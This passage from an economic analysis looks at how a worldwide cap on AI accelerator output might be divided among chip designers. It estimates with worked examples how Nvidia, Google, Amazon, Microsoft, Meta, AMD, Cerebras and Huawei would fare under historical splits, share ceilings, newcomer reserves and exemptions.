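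Lawmakers from both parties were less welcoming at a Senate hearing on 3 December, where they pressed Huang about smuggling and his closeness to Trump. He conceded that buyers had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the executives' testimony had dealt "a serious blow to the company's credibility".

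The company's tone on regulation has become more cooperative. Huang told the Senate committee that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully, whatever the outcome, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. He also said he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. During his absence, the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. In Nvidia's announcement, the committee's chairman, Harvey Jones, promised to work with government on "a robust framework" to protect national security "while supporting continued technological innovation".

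All of this is weak evidence that Nvidia would accept a limit on how many chips the world makes, because it concerns who may have the chips and because a company facing investigations has reason to sound cooperative. The scrutiny might affect which version of a cap Nvidia would prefer, though. Nvidia has an ally in the White House but critics in both parties in Congress, so letting officials revise its share every year would be a large risk. A fixed formula would protect it better after Trump leaves office.

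### The least it could accept

A 2025 base period would probably suit Nvidia best, since that was when its share of high-bandwidth memory rose sharply. Including 2026 would probably help its rivals more. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110 percent in the year to October, but Broadcom's forecast for its AI chips implies even faster growth.

Nvidia's quota would be largest if regulators measured past output in dollars. But if they also measured future output in dollars, every price rise would use up quota, and Nvidia could not collect any scarcity rent. Measuring both in H100-equivalents seems the better compromise for Nvidia. It had about two-thirds of output by that measure at the end of 2025, and it could raise prices and improve memory and networking without using up more quota.

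The share Nvidia would insist on depends on what it privately expects to happen without a cap. If it thinks it can hold its present share, even a split based on past sales may not be enough. If it expects to fall to half the market, about 56 percent of the capped total would protect its profit at an elasticity of 2, provided the cap rose with demand. Reserving 10 percent for newcomers would reduce Nvidia's share to 59 percent, which is still above that level.

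The table shows how much Nvidia's profit in the earlier example would change under four rules, compared with no cap. The equal split gives each of the five largest designers a fifth of the total.

| Rule | Nvidia's units | Expects 65.5% without a cap: elasticity 1 / 2 | Expects 50% without a cap: elasticity 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical split | 45.9 | +13% / −10% | +48% / +17% |
| Historical split with 10% reserve | 41.3 | +2% / −19% | +33% / +6% |
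| 40% share ceiling | 28.0 | −31% / −45% | −10% / −28% |
| Equal split | 14.0 | −66% / −73% | −55% / −64% |

A 40 percent ceiling would hurt Nvidia in all four cases, and the damage could outlast the cap. Nvidia's rivals together would make 50 percent more units than Nvidia, so developers would have much more reason to write software for the rivals' chips. Nvidia would almost certainly fight the ceiling.

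An equal split would be worse still for Nvidia, though AMD, Amazon and Huawei would struggle to use all of their quotas. Each would be allowed 14 units, and none of them makes more than 5 now. If each only doubled its output, while Nvidia and Google filled their quotas, the world would make about 54 units instead of 70 and the price would rise further. Nvidia's profit would still fall by about half at an elasticity of 1, even if it had expected to keep its present share.

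## What would Google, Amazon and other cloud companies want?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft would face a cap as both suppliers and customers. They design their own accelerators, buy others from Nvidia and rent out computing power from both. Meta also designs and buys accelerators, but it has no cloud business. These companies also do business with their rivals. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Amazon listed Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle among the companies that had signed new agreements with AWS, its cloud division.

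If a cap raised chip prices, cloud companies would pay more for the chips they buy but could also charge more for the computing power they rent out. Each company's gain or loss would depend largely on how many chips it could still make for itself.

### Making chips or buying them

Suppose a company needs d units of computing power a year, and its quota lets it make m of them. A unit of its own design costs c, including what it pays its design partner, and a unit from another designer costs p. The company's yearly chip bill is

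m × c + (d − m) × p = d × p − m × (p − c).

Each unit of quota therefore saves the company p − c, the market price minus the cost of making the chip.

In a simple example, two companies each need 20 units. Without a cap, one (the "maker") produces 16 of its own units and the other (the "buyer") produces only 1. Each unit they produce themselves costs them 40. A cap raises the market price from 100 to about 120, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2.

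| | Maker | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Own output without a cap | 16 | 1 |
| Chip bill without a cap | 1,040 | 1,940 |
| Own output under a historical split | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Chip bill under a historical split | 1,504 | 2,344 |
| Chip bill under a 40% share ceiling | 842 | 2,303 |
| Chip bill under the cap with no quota | 2,400 | 2,400 |

A historical split raises the maker's bill by 464 and the buyer's by 404. The maker's rises more because it has to replace 4.8 units that cost 40 each with units that cost 120 each. But compared with having no quota, the historical split saves the maker 896 and the buyer only 56. Under a 40 percent share ceiling, which lets Nvidia's rivals expand by about 22 percent, the maker would pay less for its chips than before.

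The chip bill leaves out rental income. If both companies rent out half of their computing power, and the rent over a chip's life rises by as much as its price, each takes in another 200. With that income included, the historical split costs the maker 264 and the buyer 204. The higher price helps the maker, which produces 16 units and uses only 10, but the cut in its output outweighs that gain. The maker would break even with a quota of 14.5 units and the buyer with 3.25, more than three times what the buyer makes without a cap.

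If demand is less elastic, the buyer does much worse. At an elasticity of 1, the price rises to about 143, and the historical split costs the buyer 418 and the maker 236. These figures somewhat overstate the losses, because both companies would presumably buy fewer chips at the higher price.

### What each company owns

Google is the large company closest to the maker in this example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and that almost 4 million of them were TPUs. The table gives Epoch's estimates for the four largest owners. Its last column shows roughly what share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue came from each company, according to Epoch's account of its methods.

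| Company | H100-equivalents owned, end of 2025 | Main source | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | Its own TPUs | 9% |
| Microsoft | 3.4 million | Nvidia | 21% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | Nvidia, then Trainium | 9% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Nvidia | 13% |

(The totals leave out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips.)

About half of Google's machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, but Google still seems to have more computing power than its own products need. Higher rental prices would therefore help Google if its quota were large enough. Meta, by contrast, has no computing power to rent out and has signed large contracts to rent more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

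A cap would also make the chips already in data centres more valuable, no matter how governments divided the new ones. Most of that gain would go to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that these four and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Suppose the buyer in the example also owns 30 units of older chips and rents out 15 of them. If the shortage makes each rented unit worth 10 more over the rest of its life, the company gains 150, which offsets most of the 204 it loses on new chips at an elasticity of 2. Microsoft might therefore object less to a cap than to a historical split. It would have to wait for some of the gain, because customers with long-term contracts would pay the old rent until their contracts ended.

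### Google has more customers than TPUs

For years Google kept its TPUs in its own data centres, where it used them or rented them out. It first delivered some to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 but was still keeping most of them, as Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reports. It also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. Oracle will offer TPUs on its own cloud from 2027.

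Anthropic is the largest known outside buyer of TPUs. It ordered $21 billion of them through Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to roughly 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the year's TPU production. Meta has so far been a cloud customer, with a six-year contract worth more than $10 billion.

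Google could probably make full use of a larger quota. In October 2025, ServerNews' *Google вынуждена отказывать клиентам из-за нехватки ИИ-ускорителей* reported that Google was turning customers away for lack of TPUs and that even TPUs seven or eight years old were fully in use. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch says Google installs large numbers of Nvidia GPUs only because it can't get enough TPUs. Each additional TPU could therefore replace a purchase from Nvidia or go to a waiting customer.

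Most of Google's outside sales are still to come, so the base period used to set quotas matters a great deal to it. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July that the great majority of revenue from existing TPU deals would arrive in 2027. The investment bank TD Cowen forecasts TPU sales of $62.5 billion for that year, and Wells Fargo forecasts $99 billion, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026). If governments based quotas on 2025 output, Google might not have enough quota to fill the orders it has already accepted, and would then have to choose between supplying its customers and meeting its own needs.

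Google has also begun building up a stock of unsold TPU systems, and Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* describes how this strains its cash. Like Nvidia's stock of H200s, these systems would earn quota only if governments counted production.

Estimates of Google's margin on TPU sales differ widely. In August, Morgan Stanley forecast a gross margin of 30 percent, while Jeremy Saltzberg of the investment firm Check Capital told Reuters he had no reason to expect a margin much different from Nvidia's. With a 30 percent margin, a historical split would raise Google's profit on TPU sales by about 16 percent at an elasticity of 2. If the margin is close to Nvidia's, Google's profit on those sales would fall by about as much as Nvidia's.

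Still, Google would do better with a ceiling that restricted only Nvidia.

### Amazon would want a late base period

Amazon's chip programme is smaller than Google's but growing quickly. In July 2026 its custom chips, which include general-purpose processors as well as Trainium, were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍) reports that three months later Amazon said customers' revenue commitments for these chips had grown more than 20-fold in a year. Jassy also said that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.3 million a year, presumably including Nvidia's.

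Much of the demand for Trainium comes from Anthropic, which had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at Amazon's campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 760,000 chips, more than half of the 1.4 million that Amazon had reported by February. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to expand further, aiming to have one gigawatt of Trainium capacity in operation by the end of the year.

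Amazon has so far kept Trainium in its own cloud. Jassy told investors in October that the company intends to offer the chips elsewhere by the end of 2027, because customers keep asking for them.

Amazon would therefore lose heavily if governments used an early base period. In the 100-unit example, a historical split would cut its output from 4.9 units to 3.4. If it had expected to stay at 4.9, it would have to buy 1.5 units at 120 each instead of making them at 40 each, which would cost an extra 120 in total. If it had expected to grow to 10 units, it would have to buy 6.6 and pay an extra 528.

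An updated split would do little for Amazon once a cap held its output down. A base period that included 2026 might suit it better. Outsiders can't tell how much better, because Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips than in those for any other designer's chips.

### Microsoft and Meta have little history to claim

Microsoft's current accelerator is the Maia 200, and Meta's belong to the MTIA series, according to *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* by the data-centre firm Introl. Epoch AI reports that both companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do. Quotas based on past output would leave Microsoft and Meta dependent on other designers just as prices rose.

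Microsoft accounts for 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which corresponds to about 14 of the 100 units in the example. If it kept that share under a historical split, it would get fewer than 10 units and pay about 20 more for each.

It might not even keep that share. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies partly to keep a few large customers from dominating the market. When chips are scarce, Nvidia is certain to sell its whole quota, so it could send more to those smaller companies at little cost. The largest cloud companies also pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia's servers than smaller ones do, and Nvidia would have less reason to keep offering that discount.

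Microsoft and Meta would probably resist a historical split. A newcomer reserve would suit them better if it were open to large companies with small chip programmes. They might also favour dividing the chips among buyers, as Sastry and colleagues' compute reserve would, because they have bought far more accelerators than they have designed.

Microsoft and Meta could also gain by lobbying for AMD. The research firm Omdia estimates that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30 percent, although Epoch considers both figures high. General Motors and Chrysler similarly pressed Japan for larger quotas for Isuzu and Mitsubishi. A share ceiling would help AMD, but it would also give more quota to Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and with Meta in advertising.

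### Broadcom and Marvell would depend on their customers' quotas

If the quotas for TPUs and Trainium went to Google and Amazon, Broadcom and Marvell's income would depend on how many of those chips the cloud companies could order.

Under a historical split, Broadcom would supply 30 percent fewer TPUs. At a gross margin of 50 percent, it would have to raise its price by about 21 percent to earn the same gross profit. In the example, that would raise Google's cost from 40 to about 49 per unit. This is still far below the market price of 120, so Google would rather pay the increase than leave quota unused. Google could threaten to move its next TPU to another partner, but designing the new chip would take time, and the shortage would make any delay expensive.

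Marvell has less bargaining power than Broadcom, because it plays a smaller part in Trainium than Broadcom does in TPUs. Ries found that large or specialised suppliers shared in the Japanese carmakers' gains, which suggests that Broadcom would do better than Marvell.

Broadcom and Marvell would benefit from a share ceiling that moved quota from Nvidia to Google and Amazon. A newcomer reserve would especially help Broadcom, which also works with Meta and OpenAI.

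### An exemption for chips used in-house

Google and Amazon might ask governments to exempt the chips they design for their own data centres. They could argue that they don't sell those chips, or that many of the chips rank search results and choose advertisements instead of training advanced models. Meta could make the second argument too, since third-party estimates suggest that about half of its computing power went to recommending posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Each exempt chip would save its designer the difference between the market price and the cost of making it, without using up quota.

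Such an exemption would remove most of the cap's effect. In the example, Google and Amazon make 26.5 of the 100 units. If governments exempted those units and limited everyone else to 70, the other designers would have to cut only 3.5 units, and the world would still make 96.5.

Governments could lower the limit for everyone else to 51.5 units, which is 70 percent of what the other designers make. Total output would initially fall to 78 units. But the cut would free enough packaging and memory for another 22 units, and if Google and Amazon used all of it to make more exempt chips, output would return to 100. Microsoft and Meta would also have a strong reason to replace the chips they buy with chips they could claim as their own, perhaps by paying Nvidia or AMD to design them.

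The exemption would also protect the work that a cap is meant to slow. Pichai said in July that Google's first priority in allocating chips is to have what it needs to compete at the frontier of AI development. Chips used to rank advertisements can later be used to train or run more advanced models.

Renting out computing power makes the boundary even harder to draw. Anthropic rents some of its TPUs from Google and is buying others. If only the TPUs it buys counted toward the cap, Google could stop selling TPUs and rent out more of them. Anthropic would have the same computing power, but none of it would count toward the cap.

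Governments might instead exempt only chips that a company neither sells nor rents out. They would then have to decide whether running Gemini on a TPU for a paying business counts as Google's own use. They couldn't decide this by where the chip is installed, because cloud companies can operate equipment on a customer's site. In December 2026 AWS began letting customers run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in their own data centres on equipment that AWS operates, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

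A cloud company can also move a chip from its own products to a paying customer after installing it, so inspectors would have to keep checking how each chip was used. Outsiders can't see how the companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses (renting out computing power, running in-house AI labs and improving existing products) and says it is unclear which is largest. Counting every accelerator when it leaves the factory would avoid these problems, but companies that use their own chips would then need quota for all of those chips.

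### Why AI developers might fear the cloud companies' quotas

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They rent most of it from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Google has Gemini, and Amazon has its Nova models and a coding model called Ergo, released in December 2026.

Under a cap, a cloud company with its own quota might use its chips for its own models rather than rent them to a rival. Suppose a unit of computing power is worth 120 on the market, but Google expects to earn an extra 30 by keeping it from Anthropic and winning some of Anthropic's customers. Google would then rent it to Anthropic only for 150 or more. Other suppliers would also be short of chips, whereas without a cap Anthropic could go to another supplier, which could order more.

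Developers without their own chip designs might therefore prefer Nvidia to hold most of the quota. Nvidia also develops AI models, but it makes most of its money by selling chips to anyone who wants them. A 40 percent share ceiling would leave Google with almost as much quota as Nvidia. Developers competing with Gemini might dislike that even if the ceiling made Nvidia less powerful. OpenAI's own chip would make OpenAI less dependent on cloud companies only if OpenAI could get quota for the chip.

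Long-term contracts offer some protection. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under such contracts, which keep the chips available to it for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing services from AWS over eight years. If a contract also fixes the price, the cloud company can't collect the scarcity rent on that capacity until the contract ends. Anthropic's TPU orders offer more protection because it will own the chips.

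Cloud companies also have reasons to keep serving their rivals. Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group told Observer that he sees little use of Amazon's Nova models in his work and that Amazon's strength is as a broker of other companies' models. Amazon also profits as an investor in Anthropic, recording a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in the third quarter of 2025, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out*.

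Even a direct competitor may rent out computing power if the price is high enough. In 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic is to pay up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium, which suggests that developers might also have to pay high prices under a cap.

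The contracts would do less to protect developers' growth. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A contract for today's chips would keep its models running, but to keep growing that fast, OpenAI would need new agreements with cloud companies that have scarce chips and competing models of their own. Some existing contracts may also excuse a supplier that can't deliver because of a government limit.

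Governments could require companies to honour existing supply contracts as a condition of receiving quota. That would help OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they already have large contracts. Start-ups without contracts would have to compete for the remaining computing power.

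## What would AMD and newer designers want?

AMD has more to fear from a historical split than Nvidia does, because it expects to grow so quickly. It made about 5 percent of the largest designers' output at the end of 2025, according to Voronoi. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's accelerators brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. AMD forecasts accelerator sales in the low $40 billions for 2027, or about five times as much per quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *AMD Stock Climbs After Management Lifts 2027 Data Center Outlook*.

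### Orders that AMD has yet to fill

Much of that growth depends on three AI developers. OpenAI (2025) agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several chip generations, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. (Large AI contracts often state the power the equipment will draw instead of the number of chips.) In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as its purchases grow. The shares cost one cent each, and the last stage requires AMD's share price to reach $600, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*.

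In February 2026 Meta signed a similar agreement for up to $60 billion of chips over five years, with a warrant for the same number of shares. In July Anthropic agreed to take up to two gigawatts of chips from early 2027, and AMD promised to invest as much as $5 billion in Anthropic, as The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* reports.

AMD has only begun to deliver. It recorded a charge of about $1.1 billion for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as shipments started to increase. It expects to say more in 2027 about when OpenAI and Meta might meet the conditions, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. Su told analysts in November that AMD had secured the wafers, packaging and memory for much higher output (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center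 revenue growth*).

AMD's share of world output will grow less than its sales, because its rivals are growing too. Analysts' packaging forecasts in Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* imply that AMD's accelerators, not counting its server processors, will rise from about 6 percent of CoWoS wafers in 2026 to 10 percent in 2027. Nvidia's and AMD's revenue forecasts suggest a smaller rise, to perhaps 7 percent of output.

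### Which base period would win AMD over?

Suppose AMD expects to make 10 of the industry's 100 units in 2027, and a cap limits the industry to 70. AMD forecasts a company-wide gross margin of 55 percent in the last quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). If its accelerators earn the same margin, a unit that sells for 100 without a cap costs AMD 45 to make.

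Under the break-even formula, AMD then needs 8 percent of the capped total at an elasticity of 1, or 10.5 percent at an elasticity of 2. The table compares AMD's profit under several rules with what it would earn in 2027 without a cap.

| Basis for the shares | AMD's share | AMD's units | Change in profit, elasticity 1 | Change in profit, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in late 2025 | 5% | 3.5 | −38% | −53% |
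| Output in 2026 (estimate) | 6% | 4.2 | −25% | −43% |
| Late 2025, with a 40% share ceiling | 8.7% | 6.1 | +9% | −17% |
| Output or orders for 2027 | 10% | 7.0 | +25% | −5% |
| Output in the third quarter of 2024 | 12% | 8.4 | +49% | +14% |

If AMD expected to stay at 5 percent of the market, the first rule would raise its profit by 25 percent at an elasticity of 1. But the rule would leave AMD worse off if it expected its share to grow even to 7 percent without the cap, since it would then need at least 5.6 percent of the capped total to earn the same profit.

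Moving the base period forward by a year would barely help AMD, because it began shipping its new generation of accelerators late in 2026. AMD would need a base period that ran into 2027 or went back to its unusually good months in 2024. The 2024 option would be hard to defend, since those months relied partly on the El Capitan supercomputer and using them would ignore two years of growth by everyone else.

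A share ceiling could also win AMD's support. At an elasticity of 1, AMD would gain from any ceiling below about 45 percent on its rivals' shares. At an elasticity of 2, the ceiling would have to be around 36 percent for AMD to gain, which would also restrict Google.

Updating the split would help AMD only if regulators based it on orders rather than output, because the cap would hold AMD's output down. But AMD has partly paid for its orders with shares, and its agreements with OpenAI and Meta cover many years. Regulators would have to decide how much of each agreement to count. If they counted all of it, designers could increase their quotas by giving customers shares in return for very large long-term orders.

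The warrants also give OpenAI and Meta a reason to lobby for AMD. At a share price of $540, the 320 million shares would be worth about $170 billion, according to Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. If a cap kept AMD from delivering six gigawatts to each customer, OpenAI and Meta might never get some of those shares. AMD's other shareholders would then keep more of the company, but that would make up for only a small part of their loss from the cap.

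Server processors would also soften the effect of an accelerator cap on AMD, because the cap would not cover them. AMD expects its revenue from them to double in 2027, partly because AI agents need many ordinary processors. Some of its newest server chips use CoWoS packaging, so a cap on accelerators could free packaging capacity for them.

### Designers with almost no past output

Under a historical split, a designer that made nothing in the base period gets nothing, however good its chip is.

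Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, has a short sales history. It expects revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026, and most of its $26.1 billion of contracted future work comes from OpenAI, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* reports that the company also expects revenue to triple in 2027. Revenue in 2027 would then be about five times its sales rate in the third quarter of 2025.

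Cerebras's manufacturing capacity should grow more than tenfold during 2026, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth*. But *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that the company is behind schedule on its OpenAI contract because it lacks data centres. If the base period closed during such a delay, Cerebras would lose quota for years because of a temporary shortage of data centres.

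OpenAI's own chip is newer still. NAND Research's *Call Notes Quarterly Semiconductor Update March 2026* (2026) forecast production around 2027, but Broadcom has already begun shipping the chip. Even a base period covering all of 2026 would include only the first few months of output.

Before its deal with Nvidia, Groq told investors that it expected $500 million of revenue in 2025. If Nvidia could count Groq's output as its own, the deal would have given Nvidia quota as well as technology.

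The AI chip start-ups Etched and Tenstorrent have even weaker claims. Etched designs chips specifically for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Epoch AI names neither company among the established start-ups and thinks that companies outside its list may not have sold any chips.

These companies would presumably all want a newcomer reserve, though they would have to share it with much bigger applicants such as Qualcomm. Qualcomm has long been known for phone processors, but it now has a $60 billion agreement to supply Amazon with AI chips for data centres.

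### How large a reserve does one product need?

OpenAI's order from Cerebras gives a rough idea of what a newer designer would want. The agreement covers 750 megawatts and is worth over $20 billion, according to Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Spread evenly over three years, the order comes to 250 megawatts a year.

Epoch AI equates a gigawatt of Google's chips with about 600,000 TPUs. If each is a TPU v7, which equals about 2.3 H100s, a gigawatt provides roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, Cerebras would need quota for about 345,000 H100-equivalents a year.

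The designers that Epoch tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If output grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and a cap allowed 70 percent of that, the capped total would be about 17.5 million. Cerebras's order would take up 2 percent of it.

A start-up could survive on less. Cerebras spent $178 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $710 million a year. At the gross margin of about 48 percent it forecasts for the next quarter, it needs roughly $1.5 billion in yearly revenue to cover that spending. It would have to sell about 55 megawatts, or 0.4 percent of the capped total, at the OpenAI contract's average price of $27 million per megawatt. This estimate is probably too low, because part of the price pays for running the systems.

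A limit like the EPA's for new refrigerant importers, less than 0.1 percent of the total per company, would therefore be far too small. It would allow Cerebras less than a quarter of even that lower estimate. Refrigerant importers can make money on small volumes, but a chip designer has to sell enough chips to recover the cost of designing them.

At the other extreme, one gigawatt of OpenAI's own chips each year would use 8 percent of the capped total. A 10 percent reserve could support OpenAI at that scale and one company like Cerebras, but would leave nothing for Qualcomm, Etched or Tenstorrent. Governments that wanted several start-ups to survive would have to limit each company's share, perhaps to 1 or 2 percent.

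### How established designers could capture the reserve

Established designers would have a strong reason to buy start-ups for their quota. At an elasticity of 2, Nvidia earns about 90 on each unit it sells under the cap. A start-up with one unit of reserved quota would be worth nearly 450 to Nvidia over five years, even if Nvidia abandoned the start-up's chip.

Designers were already buying and investing in start-ups before anyone offered them quota. Nvidia made a deal with Groq, and AMD plans to finish buying Taalas, which builds AI models directly into its chips, by the end of 2026. AMD has also invested in Cerebras, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*, and sells it accelerators. OpenAI holds warrants in both AMD and Cerebras and is developing its own chip, so it could benefit from the reserve through more than one company.

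Regulators could treat companies under common control as one applicant. But a small stake may give an investor little control, and a company may gain a lot of control over another without fully buying it. A test based only on majority ownership might have missed the Groq deal.

A stricter rule would return a newcomer's quota to the reserve whenever an established designer took over the company or its main technology. That would remove the reason to buy a start-up just for its quota. It would also make start-ups harder to finance, since many investors expect to get their money back by selling the company. Regulators could reduce that problem by letting the buyer keep the quota for a few years, but only to make the start-up's design.

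Established designers might also get a newcomer to make their chips under the newcomer's name. To prevent this, regulators would have to check who developed each design, which is hard when several companies contribute to one chip, as with Google's TPUs.

### Chips that use no high-bandwidth memory

The unit used to measure the cap could matter more to Cerebras than the size of the reserve. Its processor keeps data in memory on the wafer, so it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging. If governments measured the cap in HBM or CoWoS wafers, Cerebras could have as many processors as TSMC would make for it.

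That could become a large gap in the cap. Cerebras's latest system, the CS-4, has three wafer-sized processors and a stated speed of 750 petaflops (750,000 trillion operations per second), according to Sacra. If that figure refers to the same 8-bit arithmetic used to rate the H100, each wafer equals about 126 H100s, and 10,000 wafers a year would add nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The real number could be much lower, because Cerebras (2026) describes its processor as optimised for sparse calculations, in which a chip skips zeros, and companies often include the skipped work in their headline speeds.

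An HBM cap would still partly affect Cerebras, because it now uses AMD's accelerators, which need HBM, to process users' prompts before its own chips generate the answers. Established designers could also avoid the cap by making chips that don't need HBM. Nvidia could expand production of Groq's design, which, like Cerebras's, keeps data in on-chip memory, while its main products remained under the cap.

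Counting H100-equivalents would close the gap, but Cerebras might still do well. A chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and memory speed often limits how fast it can work. The CS-4 can move 129,600 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for an H100. For each H100-equivalent of quota, the CS-4 would have about 100 times as much memory speed as an H100. On-chip memory holds much less than HBM, so a large model has to be spread across many processors, but a limit based on peak speed doesn't account for that drawback.

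Measuring quota use by peak speed would penalize designs whose advantage comes from fitting in more arithmetic units. A chip that could only run transformers might use as much quota as a general-purpose accelerator, even though it could do fewer kinds of work. Designers of such chips would probably ask regulators to count the chips at a discount, arguing that a cap should mainly restrict the training of new models.

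A discount for every chip built to run models would leave a large part of the market lightly restricted. AMD's managers say that running models, rather than training them, now drives most demand for AI computing. These chips can also help with training, since developers run models to produce training data and test new methods. A discount is easier to justify for a chip like Taalas's, which has one model built into it and can't simply be loaded with a more advanced one.

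### Huawei and Cambricon

For Chinese designers, China's national share would matter more than the rule for dividing quota among firms. Huawei had about 3 percent of the large designers' output at the end of 2025. Cambricon sold about 110,000 accelerators that year, each equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100. Its sales made up less than 0.3 percent of the world total.

Three percent of a 17.5 million cap would be 525,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Huawei made in 2025. That share would leave no room for Huawei to grow, or for Cambricon to make the 500,000 chips that Bloomberg reports it is targeting for 2026. If Cambricon reached that target and Huawei doubled its output, as it reportedly planned to do with its main chip, the two would need about 7 percent of the cap.

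China would be unlikely to accept a share based on years when American export controls restricted its memory supply, especially while it is trying to replace foreign accelerators. It might ask for quota in proportion to its chip purchases, its economy or its planned factories. Any of these methods would take quota from American designers, so Nvidia and AMD could both oppose a generous Chinese share even if they disagreed on everything else.

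If China won a larger national share, its government would face the same choice between old and new designers. Dividing the quota by 2025 output would give Huawei about 95 percent of the combined allocation for Huawei and Cambricon. Cambricon would then have the same complaint against Huawei that AMD has against Nvidia.

### Would quotas slow chip innovation?

Fixed quotas could discourage new designs because a better chip would no longer win its designer a larger share of the market. Suppose an improvement lets any designer charge 10 percent more per unit. With an elasticity of 2 and quotas based on late 2025, the improvement would be worth about 550 a year to Nvidia and 42 to AMD. A start-up without a quota would gain nothing unless it sold the idea.

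Nvidia would still have a reason to improve its chips, since it could charge more for each unit of quota if they were better. But the start-up's best option might be to license its design to Nvidia, which could use the improvement on 13 times as many units as AMD. Over time, more of the industry's research would probably take place inside Nvidia or depend on its approval. Ideas that threatened Nvidia's existing software and products might never reach the market.

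Japan's car quotas had a similarly mixed effect. Established carmakers kept improving their models, but Daihatsu could not enter the American market. The comparison is imperfect because Japanese companies still competed with American carmakers, whose output was unrestricted, whereas a worldwide accelerator cap would leave no uncapped competitors.

A newcomer reserve would reduce the harm, but only if companies could grow beyond their initial share. Under the EPA's rule, a newcomer would keep roughly the share it started with, even if its chip were far better than Nvidia's. Governments could instead give more quota each year to newcomers that sold everything they made to independent customers. The extra quota would have to come from established designers or from increases in the cap.

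Governments could also divide part of the total according to efficiency. They might allocate 63 of the 70 units by past output and the other seven to the designs that use the least electricity for a given amount of computing. AMD or a start-up could win some of those seven units with a more efficient chip, without raising the total. Nvidia could win them too, and its larger research budget would help.

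Choosing what to reward is difficult because greater efficiency can undermine a cap. If governments limited the number of wafers, a designer that got 20 percent more computing power from each wafer could sell 20 percent more computing power. That would encourage innovation but give AI developers more computing power than the cap was supposed to allow. Rewarding lower electricity use within a fixed number of H100-equivalents would conflict less with the cap's purpose, though cheaper operation could still let developers run their chips more intensively.

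New competitors could lower prices and reduce customers' dependence on Nvidia, so there is a case for letting new designs compete even if computing power grows no faster. AMD and the start-ups would both have good reason to make that case, but they would disagree about who should benefit. In the example, a 10 percent reserve would cut AMD's allocation under the 2025 split from 3.5 units to about 3.2, when AMD already wanted at least 5.6.

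## What changes if quota is auctioned or can be sold?

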